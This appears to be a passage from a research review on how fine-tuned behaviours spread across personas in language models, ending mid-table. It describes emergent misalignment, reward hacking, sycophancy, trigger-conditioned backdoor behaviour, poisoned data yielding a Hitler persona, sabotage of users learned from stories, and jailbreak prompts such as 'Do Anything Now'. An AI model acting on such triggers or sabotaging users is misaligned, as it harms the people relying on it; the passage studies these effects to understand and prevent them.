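The second version of the experiment tested the effect of distance directly. In the first stage, the model learned to respond to 8,000 web passages under one prompt as it would have responded under another. In the second stage, it learned a behaviour under the first prompt. Matching a prompt to the default made the later behaviour less narrow in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also matched prompts to personas other than the default. The table gives their results for the playful mentor, the persona based on OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.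 The last three columns show narrowness in percentage points.

| First stage | Mentor's distance from the default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor matched to amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor matched to angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor matched to competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
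| Echo matched to amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

The last row is a control, in which an "echo" of extinct societies was trained to respond like an amnesiac. This training was unrelated to the mentor, and the mentor's distance from the default hardly changed. But sycophancy still became 9.1 points less narrow and reward hacking 7.5 points narrower, so changes of that size can evidently occur with almost no change in distance.

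Compared with this control, matching the mentor to the default still reduced narrowness a lot for sycophancy and reward hacking, and it produced the lowest narrowness in every column. The rows for the amnesiac, the angel and the competitor are harder to interpret. They lie between the default row and the untreated model for all three behaviours, but for sycophancy they differ from the echo control by only 3 to 6 points. Narrowness also doesn't consistently increase with the mentor's distance from the default. Of the three, the competitor left the mentor furthest from the default but gave the lowest narrowness for goblins.

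It is odd that matching the mentor to an amnesiac more than halves the mentor's distance from the default. The amnesiac and the default may respond to web text in similar ways. Or any training that overrides the mentor prompt's usual effect may teach the model to partly ignore the prompt. The second possibility would also explain the default row. If the model responds to the mentor prompt as though it weren't there, training under the prompt is much the same as training without it, and every theory predicts that the behaviour will spread.

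The goblin results count against the claim that distance is what matters. Matching the mentor to the default removed 94% of the distance, but goblins learned under the mentor prompt remained narrow by 51.3 points, compared with 16.6 points when Qwen learned about goblins as "a helpful assistant". The mentor prompt must still have differed from the default in some way that the average over web text does not capture, possibly because the model had learned to ignore the prompt only when reading web pages.

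### Distance from a persona or distance between prompts

A prompt can be far from the default without describing a character, because the distance also reflects changes in tone, format or expected length. Zhao and colleagues list 16 system prompts. Twelve describe someone, counting "You are a helpful assistant", three give instructions, such as keeping the reasoning short, and one is a string of random words and symbols in several languages. Each behaviour had 15 training prompts, so some of the data points in the correlations involve no local persona.

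There is also a reason to expect the correlation even in a network that represents no characters. Take one layer that multiplies its input activations *h* by a matrix *W*. A training step on an example with activations *h*ᵣ changes the matrix by

Δ*W* = −η*g h*ᵣᵀ,

where η is the step size and *g* is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output. In another context, with activations *h*ₛ, the output of the layer changes by

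Δ*W h*ₛ = −η*g* (*h*ᵣ·*h*ₛ).

The more similar a layer's activations are in training and in later use, the more of the trained change carries over. A full language model is far more complicated than one layer, but it should show some of the same tendency. Training under a prompt that produces unusual activations should therefore limit how much of what the model learns carries over to other prompts, whether the training prompt describes a homunculus or just asks for answers in French in capital letters.

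On this simpler account, spread depends on how similar the training prompt is to the test prompt, whereas on the Persona Hierarchy Model it depends on how close the training prompt is to the default. The two are easy to confuse because a prompt far from the default is often far from most other prompts as well, and narrowness averages over all of them. Their predictions differ for particular pairs of prompts. Suppose the angel and the counsellor are close to each other and both are far from the default. The simpler account predicts that a habit learned by the angel will appear in the counsellor, while the hierarchy predicts that it will mostly stay with the angel. The persona-mediated view would also predict spread from angel to counsellor if the characters are similar, so the hierarchy is a special version of that view in which spread depends mostly on one persona, the default.

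Plotting each pair of prompts separately in a training grid like the one Zhao and colleagues built could answer this. Matching the mentor to the amnesiac could also help answer it. If the mentor really became more like the amnesiac, a habit learned under the mentor prompt should now appear under the amnesiac prompt in particular. This effect would barely change an average over all the other prompts.

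### Triggers with and without a character

Being recognisable isn't enough to make a prompt confine a behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations with risky financial advice, each under the same one-line system prompt, and then asked it general questions outside finance. They used four different prompts in four separate runs:

| Training prompt | Misaligned under this prompt | Misaligned under other prompts | Narrowness |
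|---|---|---|---|
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 8 |
| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 11 |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 21 |
| "You are a homunculus" | 67.0% | 27.7% | 39 |

The model mostly did not make its bad advice depend on the deployment code, even though a string of eight random characters is very easy to recognise. The homunculus prompt confined the behaviour much better, and the date, which gives some information about the situation, came second. This supports the idea that a persona confines a trait more naturally than an arbitrary string does. However, the evidence comes from a single persona, and the simpler account based on similarity predicts the same order, because a prompt to speak as an alchemist's creation presumably changes the model's activity far more than a code does. The homunculus prompt also did not confine the trait completely, since more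 than a quarter of the answers under other prompts were misaligned.

Under other conditions, training under a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a learned trait from appearing once the prompt is removed, as Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They call this conditionalization and point out that it can make inoculation prompting look more selective than it is, since a fixed prompt may hold back wanted traits along with the unwanted one.

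A trigger is much more effective when the training data contrasts examples that have it with examples that don't. *Character as a Latent Variable* shows this for evil, sycophancy and a habit of making things up, traits that the paper calls characters. For each trait, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 500 examples in which a trigger came before the user's message and the answer showed the trait. Another 500 examples had the same messages with no trigger, followed by ordinary answers. Triggers included "persona: evil" and the bare word "SUDO". After training, the trait was strong when the trigger was present and close to its original level when it wasn't.

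The paper interprets this as the activation of a latent character. The result is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because half of the examples taught the models to behave normally without the trigger, so they learned a rule that was explicit in their data. By contrast, nothing in the basic training data used by Zhao and colleagues discouraged the behaviour elsewhere, so any confinement in their experiments came from how the model generalised.

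A trigger for one trait left the other two low. If the evil trigger had brought out a villain persona, one might have expected some fabrication as well, since villains lie. The evil model's activations also lay further along a direction for evil with the trigger, and stayed near their starting point without it. Both findings fit a single disposition that the trigger turns on. They give no sign of a villain persona, but they don't rule out one with other traits, because the paper measured only these three.

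Sometimes the trigger is a topic rather than a persona or a fixed phrase. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest contained no fish and were safe. Afterwards, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% of answers to a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. The prompts didn't ask the model to adopt a persona, so these answers came from the default Assistant.

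A defender of the persona-mediated view could reply that cues about fish call up a different Assistant persona. Dubiński and colleagues lean toward this view, suggesting that models learn "conditional personas" that small cues in the prompt can call up. The reply is hard to refute unless someone shows that this persona has no other new traits. It also gives up the idea that a persona's cue must relate to who is speaking.

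Another of their experiments used a dataset from Betley and colleagues in which 90 answers match facts about Hitler's life without naming him, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions share an unusual formatting instruction. When that instruction is present, models trained on this data say their name is Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten more models with an added system prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without this prompt, seven of the ten said they were Hitler in at most 1% of answers, even with the formatting instruction. With the system prompt, the models said so in nearly every answer.

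Changing the prompt to "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought Hitler back in up to 90% of answers in some models and never in others. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought him back at substantial rates, which suggests that the character was tied largely to the wording of the prompt rather than its meaning. Training with a different prompt, an instruction to give the sort of answer a famous person of the 20th century might give, produced a much tighter link, and only very similar prompts brought Hitler back. So even when training teaches a whole character, with a name and opinions, the link between the character and its context can be shallow, and it varies from one run to the next.

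### A shared persona or a shared disposition

One can restate the Persona Hierarchy Model without mentioning personas. After training under prompt *r*, let the change in the model's tendency to show a behaviour under prompt *s* be

*u*(*r*) + *w*(*r*) if *s* is the training prompt, and *u*(*r*) otherwise.

Here *u* is the part of the change that all contexts share, and *w* is the part specific to the training context. Narrowness is a rough measure of *w*. Zhao and colleagues attribute *u* to the default persona, while on the trait-level view *u* is a disposition. On both accounts, the behaviour should appear in every persona once *u* is large.

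They disagree about what determines *u*. If training strengthens a disposition directly, *u* should be about the same whichever persona the model plays during training. The goblin results contradict this on any scale. Training under the default produced goblins in 40.2% of answers under other prompts, while training under those prompts produced them in 0.4% of answers elsewhere. To explain this, the trait-level view must add that a disposition becomes general only when the training context contains nothing distinctive for it to attach to. It then predicts the same asymmetry as the Persona Hierarchy Model, because training without a system prompt offers nothing distinctive.

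The amended view and the hierarchy still differ on how the role being tested should affect the result. If the default persona carries the habit, the habit should be weaker in roles that keep little of the Assistant. After training without a system prompt, a model playing a secretary should mention goblins more often than one playing the echo of an extinct society, provided that both roles mentioned them equally often before training. If the habit is independent of any persona, the role should make no difference beyond how often it mentioned goblins before training.

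Removing the default persona's influence from a role would also help separate the goblin habit from the character, since a habit that belongs to the Assistant should disappear along with its politeness. Zhao and colleagues matched the mentor to the default, which changes the distance between the two but doesn't separate the habit from the character.

*Story Imprinting* reports that traits transfer from characters in stories to personas that resemble them, even in pre-trained models, which have no trained default persona. In these models, a few sample dialogues introduce the persona. In chat models, traits also transfer to prompted personas other than the Assistant. Traits can therefore transfer between characters that resemble each other without going through a shared default persona.

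## Whether the Assistant takes traits from characters in text

A model trained to mention goblins under a merchant prompt learns the habit while speaking as the merchant. In a story, by contrast, the model describes characters without answering anyone as one of them. *Story Imprinting* tested whether the Assistant still picks up the characters' traits.

### From a story to an ordinary chat

To make each story, the researchers first had a language model write a conversation between two people, such as John, who wants help with a draft, and Alex, who gives it. The model then added third-person narration around the dialogue. Finally, the researchers turned the story into a training example in which a user asks for a story, without mentioning the trait being studied, and the Assistant replies with the whole text. Because the dialogue and narration were written separately, the researchers could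 keep the conversation the same and change only the narrator's descriptions.

A model could fit this data by learning to write such stories without any change to the Assistant, so the researchers tested the models in ordinary chats of several turns, on situations the stories hadn't covered. A second language model played the user, and a judge model scored the replies. If a trait appears in these chats, the Assistant has taken it from a character in the stories.

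The first experiment used stories in which one person asks another for advice on everyday matters such as planning a trip. In the benign stories, both stay polite and the advice is good. In the sabotage stories, the person asking suddenly becomes abusive, and the adviser stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories each, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 showed sabotage. They then tested each model in 720 chats with a polite user and 720 with a user who insulted the Assistant once.

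When 100 sabotage stories made up under 2% of the training data, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of chats with a rude user and in none with a polite one. With a rude user, the original GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 0.3% of chats, and the models trained only on benign stories did so in 0.9%.

Some of these cases may not be sabotage. An angry user can seem to be rejecting the earlier advice, and a sycophantic model might then take it back. The researchers therefore wrote a second test with fixed messages, in which the insult has nothing to do with the advice. In one case, the user mentions an eight-month-old son and later asks whether to stir honey or mashed banana into his oatmeal. Honey can give infants botulism. The GPT-4.1 models trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never chose the dangerous option in this test. Those trained on 2,000 chose it after an insult in 8% to 64% of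 answers, depending on the question. So the Assistant does learn to sabotage from stories, but for GPT-4.1, only the first test supports the claim that 100 stories are enough.

In the second experiment, the trait shows only in the narration. The helpers give competent advice, some about spreadsheets and some to people coping with a job loss or a death, but their body language suggests which kind of task they like. One helper's fingers settle happily on the grid, while another's stop mid-keystroke. The researchers discarded any story in which either of two judge models found that the narrator named the preference. The researchers then trained Kimi-K2.6, another chat model, on 4,000 stories of one type and asked it to choose between pairs of tasks.

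| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic tasks over recommending comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helpers dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

Nobody in the stories states a preference between the tasks, and none of the stories involves the logic tasks. The model seems to have inferred a preference from outward signs of it in the stories and then expressed it as the Assistant's own. The neutral stories are an important control because fine-tuning on any stories can shift such choices. Fine-tuning on the neutral stories alone moved GPT-4.1 substantially away from spreadsheets.

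Neither experiment distinguishes between the two views, because every character who shows the trait is the same kind of helpful person. The model could have learned that helpers like the Assistant retaliate when insulted, or it could have learned to retaliate no matter which character is speaking.

### Which characters the Assistant copies

The rival-character design addresses this, and the researchers used it with five pairs. One character in each pair is a polite, competent helper, and the rival is one of the following:

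- a dismissive person who wants to get out of the conversation
- a sarcastic helper whose advice is nevertheless correct
- a saboteur who sounds like an expert but whose instructions make things worse
- a peer who works through the problem as an equal
- the person seeking help

Each dataset had 8,000 stories, 4,000 for each character. In half of the stories, someone forbids the character to do something, and the character starts bringing up bees or crows. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on each dataset and on a copy with the animals swapped, then averaged the results.

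The Assistant favoured the polite helper's animal in all five pairs. Against the dismissive character, the rates were about 50% for the helper's animal and 10% for the rival's. The gap was smallest against the person seeking help, at about 30% to 20%. The saboteur sounds like the helper but gives advice that doesn't work. The Assistant still took more from the helper, so tone isn't the only thing that matters.

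The same preference appeared in GPT-4.1, though at lower rates. It also appeared with other quirks, such as talking like a pirate after an insult, and when the user's first message contained the prohibition. The prohibition never comes that early in the stories, so the model wasn't just continuing a familiar sequence of several helpful turns.

Changing the persona changed which animal appeared. When a system prompt made the fine-tuned models dismissive or sarcastic, they mostly produced the matching character's animal, so the models had both quirks. But the dismissive prompt also brought out the sarcastic character's animal, and prompts for a saboteur or a peer mostly just suppressed the helper's animal. The quirks seem to belong to broad kinds of people rather than to the particular characters in the stories.

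The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which has had no post-training. They trained it on the plain text of the stories, with no user request, and used sample dialogues to introduce either a helpful AI assistant or Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television. The assistant favoured the helper's animal in all five pairs. Fred favoured the animals of the dismissive and sarcastic characters, although he favoured the helper's animal more than those of the peer or the person seeking help.

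This rules out one explanation of the results in chat models. In those models, the Assistant writes the stories, so training might change the Assistant's own traits, which then leak into other characters. DeepSeek-V3.1 Base had no trained Assistant whose traits could leak into Fred. But transfer was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pre-training data, so it is unclear how much transfer happens when developers train real models.

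Another experiment varied the degree of resemblance. The rival was a helper with three distinctive habits: sarcasm, numbered lists, and a closing sentence in French. The researchers gave the model system prompts that added these habits one at a time. The rival's animal tended to become more common as the prompts included more habits, and it overtook the other animal once they included two.

In one version, those two habits were the French sentence and the lists, and the prompt also told the model to be polite and avoid sarcasm. A polite assistant that writes lists and signs off in French has little of a sarcastic person's temperament, but its text can look similar to that person's. Resemblance in these experiments therefore includes writing habits as well as personality, which makes the results harder to interpret as evidence about personas alone.

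### University names

A language model asked to write about a dismissive person may change many things besides the dismissiveness. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers wrote stories in which the helper owns things like a university sweatshirt or mug, using a placeholder for the university's name and filling it in at the end. In one dataset, helpers from elite universities such as Yale and MIT bring up otters when the other person is confused, while helpers from less prestigious ones, such as Wichita State, bring up octopuses. A second dataset contains the same stories with the two groups of universities swapped.

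After training on these stories, GPT-4.1's Assistant brought up the elite helpers' animal in 49.6% of chats and the other helpers' animal in 21.7%. Opinions also transferred in another set of stories, where people argue about whether to prioritise future generations or people alive today. The Assistant favoured future generations in 54.8% of its free-form answers when the elite characters had argued for them, in 21.1% when the elite characters had argued for people alive today, and in 27.5% when universities and opinions were unrelated.

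The size of the effect varies a lot. With more narration around the dialogue, the gap between elite and other universities grew from 22 to 28 percentage points for otters and octopuses, but shrank from 25 to 3 for dolphins and elephants. In Kimi-K2.6, the gap was about 32 points at one learning rate and 3 at a higher one.

*Story Imprinting* interprets the gap as a sign that the model represents the Assistant as more like a graduate of an elite university. This could be a side effect of the Assistant's technical expertise, or post-training might have favored such a character because it was useful. Deference to prestigious sources could explain the change in opinions, but it is a poor explanation for talking about otters.

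"Wichita State" may also be a more unusual cue than "Yale". The model might tie a quirk more closely to an unusual name, much as unusual prompts kept goblins from spreading in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. The gap would then be due to how distinctive the names are, and would be little evidence about the Assistant. Repeating the experiment with obscure but prestigious institutions would help distinguish these explanations.

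### What resemblance means for the two views

The balance between the two animals depends on the persona. This result supports the view that traits spread through personas. The view that traits spread independently of personas can explain it only if a similar speaker counts as a similar context.

The same results are hard to explain by persona selection. A helper, a saboteur and a joker would all write a story about John and Alex if a user asked for one, so the story is poor evidence about who the Assistant is. It also seems unlikely that the pre-training text contains a familiar type of person who starts talking about bees when told not to do something, so training must have added this quirk to a kind of character rather than selected one that already had it. Sabotage after an insult is a weaker counterexample, because fiction has many vengeful characters.

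A defender of the persona-mediated view can reply that the stories changed how the model represents helpful people in general, and that this changed the Assistant because the model represents it as a helpful person. This explains both why the Assistant picks up arbitrary quirks and why its resemblance to the characters matters. Selection would then explain why the Assistant is helpful, but not where the new trait came from.

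The Assistant also picked up the trait from characters who don't resemble it. The 20% uptake from the person seeking help is not very surprising, because that character is polite too and differs mainly in role. The 10% uptake from the dismissive character is harder to explain. The model may have partly learned a rule that applies to everyone, to mention an animal after a prohibition, which would be a small trait-level effect alongside a larger persona-bound one. Or even the dismissive character may share something with the Assistant, since both are replying to a person who wants help.

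The 10% may also understate how far the dismissive character's quirk can spread. The Assistant could mention either animal after the same remark, so the stronger association could suppress the weaker one. In an invented example, training on stories about the dismissive character alone would lead the Assistant to mention crows in 40% of chats. Adding stories about a helper who mentions bees could reduce this to 10% without making the crow habit any more specific to dismissive people. Training on each character separately would measure how far each trait spreads, whereas the rival design measures which character has more influence.

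### Pattern matching over latent states

*Story Imprinting* offers an explanation that doesn't begin with personas. Let *L*(*x*) be the model's internal state just after the trigger, such as an insult or a prohibition, has appeared in a text *x*. In the training stories, this state comes before a behaviour *B*:

*L*(story) → *B*.

In an ordinary chat, the trigger puts the model in a different state, *L*(chat). The more closely *L*(chat) resembles *L*(story), the more likely *B* is to follow in the chat too. The researchers call this pattern matching over latent states, meaning internal states that don't appear in the text.

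Earlier replies from a polite helper would leave the model in a state similar to the one the Assistant's own earlier replies produce, while replies from a dismissive person would not. The account is also consistent with the effect of lists and French, because the state can reflect the format of a conversation as well as the people in it.

This account resembles the one-layer calculation discussed earlier, in which a trained change carries over to a new context in proportion to the similarity of the activations. It is general enough to include both views. It predicts persona-bound traits if the similarity depends mostly on who is speaking, and the same results as the trait-level view if the speaker makes no difference. It differs from persona selection because it doesn't require the model to infer anything about who the Assistant is.

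We can't yet use the account to decide between these possibilities because the researchers deliberately leave open how to compute the similarity. If the Assistant copies one character more than another, one can always conclude afterwards that its internal state was more similar to the first character's. To test the account, someone would have to choose a measure of similarity before training and check whether it predicts how much the Assistant copies each character. A measure based on the whole internal state should also predict this better than one based on character alone. Otherwise, there would be no reason to prefer this account to a persona-mediated one.

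In a preliminary result, traits did not transfer to the Assistant significantly more when the researchers wrote stories about AI characters instead of humans. A persona-based account would naturally predict more transfer from AI characters, because being an AI seems an obvious part of the Assistant's character. The result suggests that either the model treats the Assistant's helpfulness as much more important than its being an AI, or the similarity that affects transfer isn't quite similarity of character.

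### Descriptions of AI in pre-training data

*Story Imprinting* trains a finished model on a few thousand stories. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead varied the text about AI in the pre-training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. For another model, they removed most of the text about AI from the training data.

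They then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, such as designing its own successor. The table shows the rate of misaligned choices on questions drawn from the same sources as the synthetic documents. After post-training, the system prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
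|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI added only near the end | 67% | 42% |

Before post-training, the aligned documents also reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on questions from other sources. The results for the misaligned documents are harder to interpret, because a model given them throughout pre-training behaved better after post-training than one with no added documents. If the Assistant simply inherited the traits of AIs in its training text, it should have behaved worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, which would be a reason to consider inheritance and later training together.

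These figures don't show whether the effect is specific to AI characters. The questions addressed the model as an AI, and a model that had learned to prefer responsible options for any speaker would give the same answers. The documents also had little effect on the Assistant's broader personality traits, such as openness and extraversion. The aligned documents did, however, reduce signs of manipulativeness and psychopathy before post-training. This looks more like a change in how the model handles certain dilemmas than a whole new character.

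Tice and colleagues came closer to testing another persona by training a model on 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity known only as a special token. When told "You are a special token", this model made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on unchanged data. The researchers take this as some evidence that good behaviour can attach to a persona other than an AI assistant. But they had also removed text about AI from this model's training data, which reduces misaligned choices by itself, so the comparison doesn't show how much the stories contributed.

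Stories about good AIs were also much less effective than the synthetic documents. They included a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. This result differs from that of *Story Imprinting*, possibly because the stories there are close to chats, with one person asking another for help. In the fiction used by Tice and colleagues, the AI is often a minor character, and its good deeds usually happen in situations quite unlike the test questions. If transfer depends on how similar the story is to the test, a trait is less likely to transfer from such fiction.

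### A persona that post-training has to match

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person comments in the voice of the character they wanted the Assistant to become, and inserted them into about 10% of pre-training documents. Each comment judges the text before it by a written set of principles, called a constitution. The same special marker comes before each comment and, in later training, before the Assistant's replies. One model was trained on these comments throughout pre-training, and another only near the end.

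Among models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens of text, the one trained with the comments throughout chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 18 percentage points less often than one trained without them, and 19 points less often than the one trained with them only near the end. In smaller models trained on less text, these differences were about 2 and 4 points.

The values behind these choices appeared only after the right post-training. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same user requests, with either the original answers from existing datasets or new answers in the persona of the pre-training comments, written by the same generator. Because any model might benefit from the new answers, they subtracted the improvement in a model that had never read the comments. A clear extra improvement remained on the moral dilemmas, but it was much smaller for following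 the constitution and resisting jailbreaks. Using the same marker in pre-training and fine-tuning made little difference.

They call it persona binding when the Assistant takes on the earlier persona. This is different from a trait being persona-bound, which means that other personas don't have it.

Another test shows more directly that some of the content came from pre-training. Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model trained on the comments throughout pre-training still cited the missing articles at 21% of the usual rate on average, while the model never trained on the comments didn't cite them at all.

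Minder and colleagues see their results as support for the persona selection model. They argue that post-training controls which persona the Assistant becomes but can't install values the model didn't learn in pre-training. The dilemma results fit the first claim, since the model's values had little effect until post-training used a matching character. However, the matching answers also share wording and a habit of moral commentary with the pre-training comments, so similar text could explain the result without a persona. Experiments on models of at most 3 billion parameters with one kind of fine-tuning are too limited to establish the second claim. The Assistant in *Story Imprinting* acquired its habit of talking about bees well after pre-training, although a habit like that may be easier to install than a moral value.

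When Minder and colleagues wrote the comments in the third person, a smaller model followed the constitution about as poorly as one trained without comments. The stories about John and Alex are also in the third person, but the Assistant still takes on their traits. The difference may be that those stories show a character acting on a trait, while a third-person comment only describes what would be right. If so, the model needs a character to learn from, but that character doesn't have to be the Assistant or say "I". One could test this by turning the third-person comments into short scenes in which someone follows the constitution, then giving the dilemmas to several personas, some like that person and some not.

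## What the model's internal activity shows

If training on bad advice turns the Assistant into a villain, the model's activations should change in a recognisable way when it answers unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues looked for this change in GPT-4o by using the sparse autoencoder described earlier to split its activations into features.

### Features that grow during fine-tuning

They trained the autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's pre-training text, because they suspected that the representations behind this kind of generalisation form during pre-training. They then narrowed down its features in four steps:

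1. They gave the original GPT-4o and its fine-tuned copies the same 44 questions, and measured how much each feature's average activity had risen.
2. They ranked the features by this rise, averaged over nine copies trained on obviously wrong answers, and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They steered the original model towards each candidate and misaligned copies away from it, and kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.
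4. They read the passages that activated those ten.

The strongest effect came from the "toxic persona" feature mentioned earlier. OpenAI's examples of the passages that activate it most include a German fighter pilot laughing about firing on a crowd, a fan fiction character scheming to make Harry Potter marry her, and a man boasting of a foolproof system for seducing women. Steering GPT-4o towards the feature produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain. Steering away from it almost eliminated misalignment in a copy trained on insecure code, but worked less well in a copy trained on bad legal information.

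The increase in this feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the subjects Wang and colleagues tested. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already much more active, though the model gave no misaligned answers on the standard questions. Those answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code.

They propose that misalignment spreads because training on wrong answers strengthens misaligned personas that the model learned in pre-training. The results from reinforcement learning fit this explanation. A grader that returns one number per answer conveys far less information than a written example, yet training with such a grader also caused broad misalignment, which suggests that the training drew on something the model already had. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, also referred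 to characters such as "AntiGPT" and a "bad boy persona" more often when training rewarded bad advice than when it rewarded good advice.

But the ten features don't all represent one villain. Several respond to sarcasm, and others to understatement, scathing reviews or satirical lists of what not to do. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it produce more factual errors, even though most of the misaligned copies had learned from incorrect answers. If training strengthened this feature because such a character gives wrong advice, steering towards it should have produced wrong advice. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. So the explanation needs several features working together, and they could belong to several characters, one character with several sides, or no character.

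### A villain, or what villains have in common

A feature that responds to quotations from villains may represent a kind of person or something villains share, such as contempt for others. The pilot, the schemer and the seducer have different aims and live in different worlds, so the feature can't represent any one of them. Wang and colleagues interpret it as a simulated character with consistent traits, partly because it responds strongly to jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona, such as "Do Anything Now". But those prompts also tell the model to break rules, so a feature that represents disregard for rules could respond to them too.

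To decide between these readings, researchers would need passages in which a villain does something harmless or a kind character does something cruel. The pilot might order breakfast, or a kind doctor might lose her temper and say something cruel. A feature for a villainous character should be active in the breakfast passage and fairly inactive during the doctor's outburst, while a feature for cruelty should show the opposite pattern. Researchers could then use the feature to steer the model while it plays a nurse. If the feature represents cruelty, the nurse should become cruel but otherwise talk and think as before. If it represents a character, the nurse should also pick up traits of the villain that don't follow from cruelty.

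Some existing evidence bears on whether these features represent a character, but it doesn't settle the question. Many of the ten features stay active across long stretches of a document instead of responding to particular words. A feature for a speaker would do this, but so would a feature for a nasty tone. The steered answers are theatrical as well as harmful, which slightly favours a character because malice doesn't require theatricality. However, quotations from fictional villains are often theatrical, so the feature may reflect a style of writing.

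Nadaf acknowledges that he did not run the measurement that would distinguish removing a structure for misalignment from removing the model's capacity to represent a bad character. He did try to separate the Assistant's own harmful disposition from the model's ability to depict a bad author on request. He took the direction for the disposition, removed whatever it shared with the direction for depiction, and ablated what was left. If the two were separable, misalignment should have fallen much more than the ability to depict a bad author. It did not, although this was the least statistically powerful of his three tests of whether the disposition can be edited out after training.

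In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, he stopped fine-tuning from changing a small set of weight directions that misaligned models have in common. The model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones fell, but its score for how well it could portray a capable bad author also fell, from 9.31 to 3.50. When he protected a random set of directions instead, that score was 9.56. Misbehaving as the Assistant and writing a convincing villain therefore seem to rely on some of the same parameters. The persona-mediated and trait-level views both predict this overlap, the first because the Assistant would have become more like the villain, and the second because a single disposition to harm would affect both speakers.

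### Trait directions and the Assistant Axis

Chen and others build persona vectors for traits chosen in advance. As *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, researchers write one prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it, and a judge model keeps only coherent responses that match their prompt. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of responses, much like Mukherjee and colleagues' direction for unsafe advice.

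The main result is that such vectors can be used to monitor and control traits like evil and sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, and subtracting the vector can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Taking the difference between the averages cancels whatever the two sets of responses have in common, including much, but perhaps not all, of the speaker's identity. For example, a prompt asking for evil could bring out a stock villain who likes to give monologues, and the vector would then include that habit as well as evil.

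Lu and colleagues instead compare speakers. They record a model's average activations while it plays many different roles, and again while it answers as itself. The Assistant Axis runs from the average of the roles to the default state:

*a* = *h*(default) − average of *h*(role) over all roles.

Steering a model away from the Assistant end of the axis makes it more willing to identify as someone else. The axis is therefore better evidence of which character is active than a vector for evil is. But it only measures how Assistant-like the speaker is, so a saint and a murderer could have the same score.

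Nadaf used this axis to check whether his result came only from changing how Assistant-like the model was. The directions he removed during training overlapped considerably with the Assistant direction (an average cosine of 0.565, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated). When he removed the overlap from those directions and repeated the experiment, the model still gave no misaligned answers. At least in that model, fine-tuning on bad advice does more than move the model away from the Assistant.

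If the trait-level view is right, a trait direction extracted from one character should work on others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. They extracted directions from OLMo-3-7B during pre-training, before it had an Assistant. Their prompts asked what a person called Alex would do on finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and one version described Alex as someone who intends harm. When they added the resulting direction to the finished chat model, the Assistant's answers became more evil. Directions for sycophancy, rudeness and humour also transferred. The directions formed within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and even the earliest ones worked, although their cosine similarity with the final versions was only about 0.3.

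The model therefore has something like a representation of evil that applies to both Alex and the Assistant. The simplest explanation is a shared trait direction. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect is lost when a direction extracted from one character is applied to another, and steering could also have made the Assistant more like the harmful Alex in other respects. In the work on persona-dependent preferences described earlier, transfer between prompted personas was only partial. A fuller test would extract a direction for the same trait from Alex, the Assistant and a nurse, apply each direction to all three, and compare the nine results.

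### Removing a direction and steering away from it

In July 2026, Nadaf's paper and *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) both tested whether emergent misalignment depends on such directions. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a model's average activations on aligned responses from its average on misaligned ones. They call the result a persona direction, but in this report's terms it is a trait direction, because it is defined by a type of behaviour.

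The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers in the main experiments, all on models from the Qwen2.5 family. The two papers used different questions and judges, so each row is comparable only with its own controls.

| Intervention | Model | Without it | With it | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
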